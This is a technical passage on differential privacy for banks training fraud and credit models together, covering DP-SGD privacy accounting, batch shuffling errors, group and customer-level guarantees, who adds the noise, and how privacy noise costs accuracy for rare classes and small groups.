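*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of calculating ε for 10,000 steps with q = 0.0001, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A Rényi accountant gives ε = 3.43 and a privacy-loss-distribution accountant gives 1.96, but the formula of Bu and colleagues gives μ = 0.073 and ε of only 0.28. That formula approximates the total privacy loss with a bell curve. The approximation is poor at such a low σ because most of the risk comes from a few rare steps with large losses. A bank should therefore use the formula to plan a run and report an accountant's figure afterwards.

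In *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, Bok (2026) found that a new Rényi bound is tighter than the bound from privacy-loss distributions in some settings with fixed-size batches. This is because an accountant based on privacy-loss distributions must use a single worst case that holds at every value of ε, while a Rényi accountant can choose a separate worst case for each λ. Both kinds of accountant are available in Opacus and JAX-Privacy, two widely used libraries for private training.

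### One run worked through

A bank that has 200,000 training payments and trains in batches of 64 has a sampling rate q of 64/200,000, or 0.00032. One pass over the data takes 3,125 steps. If the bank trains for 100 rounds with one pass in each, T is 312,500 and each payment enters about 100 batches. Roth and colleagues used similar settings in their privacy experiment. They gave Opacus a target ε and let it choose σ, which they did not report. Their 200,000 payments per bank include the test data, so their actual q was somewhat higher.

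At σ = 1, the approximation gives

μ = 0.00032 × √312,500 × √(2.718 − 1) = 0.00032 × 559 × 1.311 = 0.23

This is the same protection as a single release with σ of about 4.3, which gives ε = 0.86 at δ = 0.00001. The same training in a fixed order gives ε = 92, so nearly all of the protection comes from using secret random batches.

The moments accountant confirms that the estimate is reasonable, giving a true upper bound of ε = 1.24. At λ = 14, the best whole-number choice, the logarithm is 0.00001885 for one step and 5.89 over 312,500 steps. Adding ln(100,000), or 11.51, and dividing by 14 gives the bound. For a run with almost the same μ, Bu and colleagues published 0.83 by the approximation and 1.19 by the moments accountant. Newer formulas for the last step of the Rényi calculation give tighter bounds, including one of 0.98 for the worked run. The approximation for that run is probably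 within about 0.01 of the true ε, because the total loss has almost no skew.

The approximation shows how ε responds to each setting:

| Change to the run | μ | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 1, 100 rounds, batch 64) | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| σ = 0.7 | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| σ = 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 20 rounds | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 400 rounds | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Batch of 256 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Batch of 1,024 | 0.94 | 4.1 |

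Running four times as many rounds raises ε as much as making batches four times as large for the same number of passes over the data, because μ depends on the product of q and the number of passes. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.7 raises ε by about the same amount, and below 0.7 ε rises steeply because σ appears in an exponent. Larger batches also have an advantage that the table doesn't show, because they spread the same noise over more records. With batches of 256, the bank could return to ε = 0.86 by raising σ to about 1.7, and the noise in each average gradient would still be less than half its original level.

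Each bank runs its own privacy accountant. A payment held by one bank affects only that bank's gradients, so the five banks' values of ε do not add up for that payment.

The calculation assumes that the observer sees the noisy result of every step, although the server receives only one update for every 3,125 steps. Chua, Kumar and colleagues cite a proof that hiding the intermediate steps doesn't justify a smaller ε in general for randomly sampled batches, even if the observer sees only the final model. Researchers have proved better bounds for convex losses, including logistic regression, which many lenders use for credit scoring, but these bounds don't apply to neural networks.

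### Shuffling the data but accounting for random sampling

A privacy accountant computes ε for a specified procedure, which may not match the training code. The most common mismatch is in how batches are formed. Most training software shuffles the records and splits them into equal-sized batches, so each record appears exactly once per pass. Abadi and colleagues also formed their batches this way, but assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient.

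Chua, Ghazi and colleagues showed that ε can be badly understated when the data is shuffled but the accountant assumes random sampling. In their example with σ = 0.5, the accountant for random sampling gave ε below 1.96, but the true value with shuffling is above 10.99, almost the same as for a fixed order. At σ = 1.3, the values are 0.031 for random sampling and 0.26 for shuffling.

Shuffling protects less because the other records can reveal which batch contains a given record. Suppose every other payment has a gradient of −1 in some direction and X's payment has +1. In a shuffled pass, every batch of 64 without X sums to −64, and the batch with X sums to −62, so an observer can look for the batch that stands out. With random sampling, the bank draws each batch separately, so the other payments don't reveal which batches contain X's.

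That lower bound also applies to the example training run. If the bank shuffled instead of sampling at random, ε would be at least 2.0 at δ = 0.00001 after the first round alone. The approximation for random sampling gives an ε of about 0.07 for that round and 0.86 for all 100 rounds.

The gap also appears in trained models. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) attacked image classifiers trained on shuffled batches with a stated ε of 1.0. With batches of 100, the measured leakage implied an ε of at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, it implied at least 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value. These tests assumed a very strong attacker. A sloppier procedure, which forms the batches first and shuffles only their order, leaked at least ε = 1.00 when the stated value was 0.1.

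Banks can easily avoid this error by using random sampling, which Opacus supports. Random sampling is slow when the data do not fit in memory, but a table of 200,000 payments fits easily. For larger datasets, Chua, Kumar and colleagues built a version that caps the batch size and fills small batches with dummy records of zero weight. On 46 million advertising records, models trained this way were as accurate as those trained with shuffling at the same σ.

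### Tuning and stopping on private data

Before the final run, a bank usually tries several learning rates, batch sizes and clipping norms, and keeps whichever works best. Each trial uses the customers' records, so the choice can reveal something about them. Abadi and colleagues point out that a bank can add up the privacy losses from all the trials, or use a tighter bound if it releases only the best model.

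Under the approximation, the total μ for separate runs is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values. Twenty tuning trials like the worked run would raise μ from 0.23 to 1.05 and ε from 0.86 to about 4.6. A bank that reported 0.86 would leave out most of the privacy loss. It could avoid the added loss by tuning on public or synthetic data.

A similar problem arises if the bank ends training when accuracy on customer data stops improving, or when ε reaches some value, since the number of steps then depends on the data. Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance because choosing them during training requires a different kind of accounting.

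### Oversampling fraud with SMOTE

Fraud models often train on altered data because fraud is so rare. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates artificial frauds by placing new records at random points between a real fraud and a similar real one. DP-SGD clips the gradient of each record, so its ε limits what one row of the enlarged table can reveal, but a customer's real payment may have influenced dozens of rows.

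Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 200,000 payments are fraudulent, and the bank uses SMOTE to raise the share of fraud to 5%, which takes about 9,500 artificial records. On average, each real fraud is used to make 19 of them and also appears itself, so it affects 20 rows. Abadi and colleagues note that the guarantee degrades when a dataset contains correlated records like these. For a group of 20 rows, μ is 20 times larger. In the worked run, it rises from 0.23 to about 4.6, and the ε that the bank can guarantee for such a payment rises from 0.86 to about 30.

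The real effect could be greater, because removing one fraud also changes which neighbours SMOTE picks for the others. Copying each fraud several times causes a simpler version of the same problem. The bank can avoid it by giving frauds more weight in the training loss and clipping afterwards, so that each payment still contributes at most C. Roth and colleagues used a loss of this general kind, focal loss, which gives more weight to payments that are hard for the model to classify.

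### Setting the noise or the scaling from private data

Suppose a bank wants to avoid clipping any gradients, so it sets the clipping threshold C to the length of the longest gradient in its data. That length is 5 without customer X, but X's unusual payment produces a gradient of length 50. The noise is proportional to C, so it is ten times larger when X is in the data, and anyone who can estimate the size of the noise can tell whether X is included. The calculated ε is no longer valid because it assumes that the noise level σC is the same with and without X.

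Abadi and colleagues recommend setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Computing that median exactly from customer data is a milder version of the same mistake. The median changes much less than the maximum when one record changes, but ε still leaves out the privacy loss from computing it. The bank could instead estimate the median from public data, or add noise to it and include the privacy loss in ε.

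Preparing the data can cause a similar leak. Banks rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 because neural networks train better that way. If a bank calculates the means and standard deviations from its training payments, removing X's payment slightly changes every other payment's features, and therefore their gradients. Clipping does not limit this combined change to C. Roth and colleagues fitted their scaling on data from the training set, and their description of the accounting covers only the training steps. With 200,000 payments, the effect on any customer is probably tiny, but the stated ε does not include it.

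### Correlated noise instead of random sampling

DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) gives a privacy guarantee without needing random batches. In DP-SGD the noise at each step is independent, so after 1,000 steps the parameters contain the sum of 1,000 noise draws. DP-FTRL makes the noise of different steps partly cancel. The original version does this by adding noise to the sums of gradients over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. The gradient total after 1,000 steps is the sum of six such blocks (512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8), so it contains only six noise draws.

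Each payment now appears in up to ten blocks, one of each size, so the noise in each block has to be about three times larger. For a payment used once, the accumulated noise after 1,000 steps is still about a quarter of what DP-SGD would need without counting the privacy gained from random sampling. If training passes over the data several times, the noise has to be larger.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues suggest that DP-FTRL may do better than DP-SGD once researchers account for shuffled batches correctly. *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?* (2023) used DP-FTRL to train models that predict the next word a user will type, with a privacy guarantee for each user. DP-FTRL could also suit DP-FedAvg among a few banks, where every bank takes part in every round, so the privacy accounting cannot rely on random selection.

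## Whose data does the guarantee protect, and from whom?

An ε of 1 can describe the protection of one payment, of everything a customer has done, or of a bank's whole dataset, depending on the unit of privacy the banks choose.

| Unit | The datasets differ in | What stays hidden at a small ε | What can still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | One payment | Whether a given payment was in the training data | A customer's habits, if they recur in many payments |
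| Customer | All the records of one person or firm | Whether the customer was in the data, and what those records contained | A bank's market share, or a wave of fraud across many accounts |
| Bank | All the records of one bank | The bank's business secrets and its customers' records | Patterns that several banks share |

When a fraud model trains on payments, DP-SGD gives an ε for one transaction, as in Roth and colleagues' experiment, and DP-FedAvg gives an ε for a whole bank. Neither directly gives a useful ε for a customer.

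### A customer with 50 transactions

Each of a customer's payments can multiply an observer's odds by a factor of up to e^ε, as each of the three directors could in the earlier example. A transaction-level ε of 1 therefore becomes an ε of 50 for a customer with 50 payments, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of up to about 5 × 10²¹.

Delta grows even faster, because each payment's factor of e^ε also multiplies the slack left by the others. As Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) explain in *ULDP-FL*, a group of k records gets the guarantee

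(kε, k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ)

With k = 50, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the new δ is about 10¹⁸. The guarantee then provides no protection, because no probability exceeds 1.

Gaussian noise allows a tighter calculation, the one already applied to SMOTE. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves that a training run with a guarantee of μ for one record has a guarantee of kμ for a group of k records. For a single noisy sum, this is because 50 payments can shift the sum 50 times as far as one payment can, while the noise stays the same. An ε of 1 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to μ = 0.268, so the guarantee for a customer with 50 payments is μ = 13.4.

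| Customer's payments | Basic bound (ε, δ) | ε at δ = 0.00001 by Gaussian scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.00001) | 1 |
| 5 | (5, 0.0027) | 6.2 |
| 10 | (10, 0.81) | 14 |
| 20 | δ above 1 | 36 |
| 50 | δ above 1 | 146 |

The last figure is larger than 50 because it is calculated with δ fixed at 0.00001. Gaussian scaling gives ε = 50 and δ = 0.998 for the same customer, but a δ that high provides almost no protection.

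*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) replaced the approximation with an exact method that treats the number of the customer's records in each batch as random and tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss. In an ordinary setting (2,000 steps, 1% sampling, σ = 1), software that used the basic bound had reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records. Ganesh's method gave finite values fairly close to k times the single-record ε. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) also sets the noise directly for whole groups of 8 to 64 records, and needs much less noise than the basic conversion.

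These calculations assume the worst case, in which all of the customer's payments push the model in the same direction. Real payments vary, so the actual leak is probably smaller. But the payments that reveal most about a person, such as a weekly transfer to a clinic or a betting site, are also the most alike, which brings them closer to the worst case.

### Limiting what one customer contributes

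A bank can obtain a customer-level guarantee by keeping at most k payments per customer and applying the group calculation. With a cap of 10, a transaction-level ε of 1 gives every customer an ε of about 14. The bank can instead average the gradients of all of a customer's payments, clip that average to C, and treat it as one record in DP-SGD. The customer then contributes at most C to a step, whether they made 5 payments or 5,000.

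Averaging works when each record belongs to one person, but a payment has a payer and a payee. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, studied the same problem with emails, which can reveal something about the sender and every recipient. They attribute each email to all of them and then choose a training set in which nobody appears more than k times. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, but a simple greedy rule did about as well as more elaborate ones in most of their tests.

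For payments, the cap would most affect supermarkets, employers and utilities, which are party to thousands of them. A fraud model might then be trained on few ordinary purchases. Ganesh and colleagues' guarantee also protects only the contents of the emails, because their neighbouring datasets have the same pattern of who wrote to whom. The equivalent guarantee for banks would protect the amount and time of a payment but not formally the fact that X paid Y, which may be the sensitive part. Ganesh and colleagues think an attack exploiting this is unlikely on realistic data, because their rule chooses records without using their contents.

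*Fed-RD* (Khan, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives separate guarantees for transactions and accounts. In its design, one party, such as a payment network, holds the transactions and the banks hold the account details. When the parties add their noise inside a secure computation, the bound on an account's Rényi privacy loss is M times the bound for a transaction, where M is the largest number of transactions in which any account takes part. Reporting only a single value, such as "ε = 1", would hide this difference.

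### Each bank protects its own records

In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022), each institution chooses its own ε and δ for the records it holds, runs DP-SGD on them and sends only the noisy result. A bank in a strict jurisdiction can choose a lower ε than its partners, and it does not need to trust the server because its updates are already private when they leave. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) defines a similar guarantee that covers everything an institution sends and holds even if the server and all the other institutions collude.

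In this arrangement, a bank loses no extra privacy by joining the federation. Its ε would be the same if it trained alone for the same number of steps with the same noise. Averaging also cancels part of the noise, because each bank draws its noise independently. On data from 23 road sensors, Liu, Hu and colleagues found that federated averaging could beat training alone once they added noise, although training alone was better without noise.

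The best results came from a compromise in which each institution keeps its own model, with a penalty for differing from the average of all the models. The strength of the penalty, λ, controls how much the institutions share, and at λ = 0 they train alone. The best λ rises as noise increases. This method beat both training alone and federated averaging at ε of about 0.5 on the sensor data, about 6 on exam scores from 139 schools, and about 1.5 on motion data from 38 wearers of smart glasses.

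The gain for banks may be smaller. Averaging cuts independent noise by a factor of 4.8 with 23 institutions, but only 2.2 with five. Choosing λ also uses private data. In a simplified calculation, the extra privacy loss from trying an average of ten values sometimes cancelled the whole advantage. Liu, Hu and colleagues add that large banks with plenty of tabular data may do best by training alone.

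Their guarantee assumes that each person has only one record across all the institutions. They note that it does not cover someone with credit cards at several banks.

### A customer with accounts at several banks

*Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) makes the same point about shoppers whose purchases are spread over several retailers. Record-level privacy protects a person as strongly as it protects a record only if that person has one record at one organisation.

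*Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (Liu and Li, 2026) defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one person's records at every institution at once, and confirms that the privacy losses add. If three banks each guarantee a customer ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, the customer's total is at most ε = 3 at δ = 0.00003. With Gaussian noise, the squares of the μ values add, which gives ε = 1.8 for three banks and 2.4 for five, both at the original δ.

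Those totals assume customer-level guarantees. If each bank's ε of 1 instead protects only a single transaction, the total ε for a customer who made 20 payments at each of three banks is about 82.

Liu and Li also find that the number of institutions an observer needs to pick one person out of n grows as log n divided by ε². For one person in a million, with each institution giving a randomised yes-or-no answer at ε = 1, the formula gives a number on the order of 100. Few customers have that many banks, so this attack is not a serious worry for a five-bank federation. But an observer who already suspects a particular customer needs much less evidence, and the totals above apply to that observer. Liu and Li also construct a case in which two institutions' outputs reveal nothing about a secret separately but reveal something when combined, so a bank can't detect the problem by testing its own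 output.

### Giving the banks one shared limit per customer

Kato and colleagues' method, ULDP-AVG, makes the banks share a single clipping norm for each customer. With N banks, a round works like this:

1. Each bank trains a separate copy of the shared model on each of its customers' records.
2. It clips each customer's update to length C and multiplies it by a weight. A customer's weights across all the banks add up to 1, so the customer's combined contribution never exceeds C.
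3. It adds up its customers' updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/√N.
4. Secure aggregation shows the server only the total, in which the noise has a standard deviation of σC.

The noise is now spread over thousands of customers instead of five banks, and no customer's ε depends on how many payments or accounts they have.

Equal weights of 1/N require no information about who banks where, but they shrink the contribution of a customer who has only one bank. Weights based on the number of records at each bank work better, especially when most of a customer's records are at one bank. Kato and colleagues designed a protocol that computes these weights while hiding the counts from the server and the other banks. It assumes that the banks have already matched their customers under common identifiers, which is itself a sensitive step. Its running time grows in proportion to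 the number of model parameters, so Kato and colleagues leave models with millions of parameters to future work.

The test used about 25,000 credit-card transactions across five simulated institutions, with 100 or 1,000 simulated customers and a model of about 4,000 parameters. At σ = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the method was about as accurate as methods that cap records, with a far smaller ε for each customer. It learned more slowly than training without noise and ended up less accurate. With 1,000 customers, some of the capping methods were more accurate, although their ε was much larger.

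The comparison favors ULDP-AVG in two ways. Kato and colleagues illustrate the weakness of group privacy with a run whose ε rises from 2.85 for one record to 2,100 for 32 records, but their conversion formula is loose. Gaussian scaling gives about 300 for 32 records, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. They also assigned transactions to customers at random, so no customer had distinctive habits. When they gave 100 simulated customers distinctive data in an image test, ULDP-AVG learned noticeably worse. Real bank customers also differ from one another, though a bank has many more than 100 of them.

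In later work, the customer-level guarantee still greatly reduces accuracy. In *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024), each participant protected its own data subjects by adding noise during local training. This resisted attacks better than record-level noise, but accuracy fell almost to that of random guessing. Other methods vary the protection within a dataset. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy*, let each record have its own privacy level, and *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) enforces personalised limits for records and users at the same time. A bank could use such methods to give stronger protection to politically exposed customers or to accounts under investigation, provided that the choice of level did not identify them.

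### What it costs to hide a whole bank

Hiding a whole bank would protect its trade secrets as well as its customers, but a small federation has too few updates to hide one among. Five banks that train for 20 rounds need a σ of about 17 to reach ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, as the account of DP-FedAvg noted. The figure comes from setting μ for the run, √20/σ, equal to the target of 0.268:

σ = √20 / 0.268 = 16.7

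If the noise goes into the sum of the updates, each parameter of the average receives noise with a standard deviation of 16.7C/5, or 3.3C. The average update has a length of at most C across all parameters. In a model with 4,000 parameters, like Kato and colleagues' fraud model, the noise has a total length of about 3.3C × √4,000, or 211C. Over 20 rounds, the useful updates can add up to at most 20C, while the accumulated noise grows by a factor of only √20, to about 940C, which is still 47 times that maximum.

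With 10,000 participants, the same σ puts noise of 0.0017C on each parameter. The whole noise vector then has a length of about 0.1C, a tenth of the longest possible average update. These figures are for a guarantee that makes a bank's real update hard to tell apart from an update of zeros. Making any two possible updates equally hard to tell apart would take twice the noise.

Much weaker noise can also hurt model performance. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, simulated 20 institutions on a synthetic task that resembles fraud scoring. Five of them sent hostile updates, and an averaging rule that discards extreme values limited the harm, giving an F1 of 0.393 without noise. When every institution added noise at σ = 0.2 to its update, F1 fell to 0.119.

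Nayak's formula gives an ε of about 9 for this run, but it assumes that each institution takes part in one round out of 20, and all of them took part in all 60 rounds. A server that receives each noisy update could therefore learn as much as an ε of about 900 allows. The noise reduced the F1 score by more than two thirds and gave the institutions almost no protection from the server.

Liu, Hu and colleagues also argue against making the whole bank the unit of privacy, because privacy law usually protects the people in the records and regulators may require banks to disclose that they take part in a federation. Five banks that want to protect trade secrets will probably have to rely on secure aggregation and contracts, and use differential privacy to protect their customers.

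### Who adds the noise

The same σ can produce very different amounts of noise in the model, depending on who adds it. With N banks there are three options:

- **Local noise.** Each bank adds noise of σC to its own update before sending it. The N independent draws add up to σC√N in the sum, or σC/√N in the average.
- **Central noise.** The banks send exact updates, and the server adds noise of σC once to the sum. The average has noise of σC/N.
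- **Distributed noise.** Each bank adds a share of σC/√N, and secure aggregation hides everything except the total. The shares add up to σC, so the average again has noise of σC/N.

The table gives the noise on each parameter of the average for the bank-level example, where σ = 16.7:

| Option | 5 banks | 10,000 participants | What a bank has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 7.5C | 0.17C | Nobody but itself |
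| Central | 3.3C | 0.0017C | The server, to keep exact updates secret and add the noise |
| Distributed | 3.3C | 0.0017C | The cryptography, and the other banks to add their shares and not collude |

With local noise, each participant adds its own noise instead of relying on a trusted server to add it to the total. The combined noise is then √N times as large for N participants, a factor of 2.2 for five banks and 100 for 10,000 participants. A small federation can therefore avoid trusting anyone with fairly little extra noise. The same factor applies when the guarantee protects a single transaction or customer rather than a whole participant, but the noise is much smaller in that case. If each bank runs DP-SGD on its own payments, it is already using local noise.

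*DPFedBank* (He, Lin and Montoya, 2024) proposes local noise for financial institutions, but sets its standard deviation σ to the sensitivity divided by ε, which leaves out δ. With a sensitivity of 1 and ε = 1, this gives σ = 1, about a quarter of the noise that a single release needs for δ = 0.00001. Khan and colleagues' design offers a choice between local Gaussian noise and noise added inside a secure computation. The second option uses a different kind of noise, drawn as whole numbers, because the cryptographic protocols can't add fractions.

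Distributed noise protects a bank less well than central noise does against the other participants, because each bank knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it. For five banks with a target of ε = 1, this raises ε against any one of the others to 1.13. If the other four pool their shares, only the fifth bank's own noise protects it, and ε rises to 2.4. *Federated f-Differential Privacy* (2021) formalizes this distinction with a weaker guarantee against one curious participant and a stronger one against a colluding group. Kato and colleagues assume that no institutions collude. Five banks could avoid that assumption if each added the full σC, which is the local option.

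## Why does the noise cost accuracy, and what decides how much?

DP-SGD reduces accuracy because clipping distorts the average gradient and the noise adds a random error to every parameter. More data reduces the error from the noise but not the distortion from clipping.

### What clipping does without any noise

*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives a small example. Training fits one number, x, to the values −3, −3 and 9 by minimising the squared distances, so the right answer is their mean, 1. The gradient for each value is x minus that value. At x = 1 the gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which cancel. With C = 1, clipping turns them into 1, 1 and −1, whose average is 1/3, so training moves x away from 1. It stops at −2.5, where two gradients of 0.5 balance the clipped gradient of −1. A million records in the same proportions would give the same result.

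Frauds often have the large gradients that clipping shortens, like the 9 above. Suppose a one-layer fraud model cannot tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones because every payment has the features of the earlier example (4.2, 0.5 and 8). If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, ordinary training would give every payment a fraud probability of 0.5%. At that probability, a legitimate payment's gradient has a length of 0.05 and a fraud's has a length of 9.1. Clipping with C = 1 leaves the legitimate gradients alone and cuts the fraud gradients to a ninth of their length, so training settles at a probability of about 0.055%. Clipping shortens some frauds' gradients much more than others', so a bank may not be able to correct for it just by flagging payments at a lower score, as it could if the error affected all scores equally.

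The bias is often smaller in practice. Chen and colleagues proved that clipping doesn't cause it when the records' gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, and found that the gradients soon became roughly symmetric on two real datasets. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) shows that, in the worst case, clipped training can stall while the average gradient still has a length of about s or s²/C, whichever is smaller, where s is the typical spread of the records' gradients. A larger C can therefore reduce the bias, but it means more noise.

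Setting C to a quantile of the gradient lengths, such as the median, doesn't remove the bias either. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) removes the bias with a schedule that changes the quantile and the step size together. According to *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), training can also fail to converge on simple problems, even without noise, when several participants, such as banks, clip their gradients before averaging.

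### How the error from noise grows and shrinks

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, found how much error privacy forces on models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. For d parameters and n records, the average loss exceeds the best achievable by about

√d / (nε)

apart from logarithmic factors. The result is scaled so that 1 is the worst possible error. Bassily and colleagues also proved that no private method can do substantially better on the hardest datasets.

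Training that uses all n records at each of T steps shows where each factor comes from:

- **Records.** One record can move the average gradient by at most C/n, so the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of σC/n.
- **Epsilon.** Protecting all T steps requires σ = √T/μ, where μ is 0.268 for ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 and grows roughly in proportion to ε.
- **Parameters.** Every parameter gets its own noise, so the length of the whole noise vector is √d times larger.

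Together these give a noise vector of length C√(dT)/(nμ) at each step. The noise from different steps partly cancels, reducing its effect by a factor of √T to C√d/(nμ), which does not depend on the number of steps T.

For 200,000 payments at ε = 1, the privacy error √d/(nμ) is 0.00004 for a model with 4 parameters, 0.0012 for one with 4,000 and 0.019 for one with a million. With only 2,000 payments, the 4,000-parameter model's privacy error rises to 0.12. Even without privacy, a model trained on n records has a sampling error of about 1/√n. The privacy error falls faster as n grows, and for 4,000 parameters at ε = 1 the two are equal at about 56,000 records. A bank with far more records than that loses little accuracy to privacy on the patterns that most of its payments share.

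The n in the formula is the number of privacy units the guarantee protects, either customers or whole banks. In the bank-level example, n was only 5, which is why the noise swamped the updates.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the formula is only a guide for them. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived an error bound for a small network. The bound's noise term grows with √T at a fixed ε, so extra training eventually hurts. They also found that classification accuracy barely changes as noise increases, then drops suddenly at a threshold.

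### Frauds in a batch of 64

If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, a batch of 64 contains 0.32 frauds on average, and 73% of batches contain none. Clipping limits each fraud's gradient to a length of C, so frauds add at most 0.32C to the summed gradient in an average step. The noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction, including the one that would improve fraud detection. At σ = 1, that is at least three times the frauds' average contribution.

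Over many steps the signal can still exceed the noise, because it adds up faster. In the worked run of 100 passes over 200,000 payments, 1,000 frauds can contribute up to 100,000C if they all push the model in the same direction, while the noise in that direction accumulates to only 559C. But a type of fraud with five known examples can contribute at most 500C, which is less than the noise. Better engineering cannot fully solve this, because the guarantee requires that one payment make almost no visible difference to the model, so five payments cannot make much difference either.

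*Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the effect of class imbalance on a very simple classifier. The classifier averages one feature over the frauds and over the legitimate payments, and puts the dividing line halfway between the two averages. If r is the number of legitimate payments per fraud, the sampling error grows with √r, while the privacy error grows with r. At a fraud rate of 0.5%, r is 199. With the number of legitimate payments held fixed, the sampling error is then 10 times larger than with equal classes, and the privacy error is about 140 times larger.

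### Why small groups lose more

The same arithmetic applies to any small group of people in the data. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, 2019) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s to 500 and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. The private run had ε = 6.23.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s |
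|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which was not rare, fell only from 99% to 98%. Without clipping, the gradients of the 8s were long enough to outweigh the noise. Clipping alone left a weak signal that the network could still follow. When clipping and noise were combined, the noise hid that signal, and longer training did not help.

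They found the same pattern in a face classifier that had few darker-skinned people in its training data, and in a federated model that predicted the next word typed by 80,000 Reddit users. Groups for which the model was already less accurate without differential privacy tended to lose the most accuracy.

In lending, the small group could be an ethnic minority or recent immigrants. A private model that errs more often about them will reject more applicants who would have repaid and approve more who will not. Lenders often already have worse information about such groups. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that credit scores track default less closely for minority applicants in US mortgage data from 2009 to 2015. Each extra point of score lowered the log odds of default by 0.010 for minority applicants and 0.015 for others. Privacy noise did not cause that gap but could widen it. Joining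 a federation helps counter this, because a group that is tiny at each bank may be large enough to learn from across five banks.

In a later bound by Xu and Chen, a group's error from privacy depends on more than its size. It also rises when clipping shortens the group's gradients more and when the group's distinguishing features are weaker relative to the noise. A large group with unusually long gradients can therefore lose more accuracy than a small one.

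Other researchers argued in 2023 that the unequal loss arose mostly because earlier experiments had reused learning rates and batch sizes chosen for training without privacy. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested that claim on six datasets at ε = 5, including income and employment records. With reused settings, DP-SGD lowered overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Choosing the settings for private training raised accuracy on all six but narrowed the gap on only three, and it removed the extra gap on one. The result also depended on the measure, since on the income data DP-SGD widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

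A lender should therefore compare error rates across groups, using the type of error that matters for its decisions, instead of assuming that a private model is or isn't fair. It could also constrain training to equalise approval rates, but *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) shows that narrowing the gap in approval rates reduces accuracy further on credit-card data.

### Larger batches

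A bank can enlarge its batches and raise σ so that ε stays the same. These settings all give the worked run an ε of about 0.86:

| Batch size | σ | Average frauds per batch | Fraud signal divided by noise, one step | Noise accumulated over 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 559C |
| 256 | 1.7 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 468C |
| 1,024 | 3.1 | 5.12 | 1.6 | 437C |
| 200,000 (all payments) | 43 | 1,000 | 23 | 426C |

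The signal in one step improves about 70-fold, but the run then has only 100 steps instead of 312,500. The accumulated noise, which matters more, falls by just 24%, and a batch of 1,024 already achieves most of that. Larger batches help much more when a run starts with a low σ; at σ = 0.5, they could cut the accumulated noise several-fold. But training then takes fewer and larger steps, which can make it unstable.

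### Smaller models and public data

Because the error grows with √d, cutting a model from 4,000 parameters to 40 reduces the noise tenfold, but the smaller model may miss combinations of features that signal fraud. *Balancing Utility and Privacy* (2025) keeps the model the same size and projects each gradient onto a smaller number of random directions, which introduces another error. Xu and Chen freeze parts of the network in stages, so later steps add noise to fewer parameters.

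A bank can also train most of the model on public data, with no loss of privacy, and use customers' records only for the final adjustments. Xu and Chen cite a 30% improvement in accuracy from this approach on other tasks, but their analysis shows that the benefit shrinks as the public data become less like the private data. This is a serious limit for banks, since nobody publishes large sets of real payments with the customer details that fraud models use. Synthetic payments are available but reflect their makers' assumptions about fraud. Features that analysts design by hand, such as the number of payments in the past hour, may help more, because the model then has less to learn from noisy gradients.

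### Class weights and other ways to favour rare cases

Giving frauds more weight in the training loss, the alternative to SMOTE suggested earlier, keeps the privacy guarantee as long as clipping comes afterwards. Rosenblatt and colleagues proved this, though Bagdasaryan and colleagues had doubted it. The proof assumes the weights are fixed in advance, so a bank should base them on a public estimate of the fraud rate instead of an exact count from its own records.

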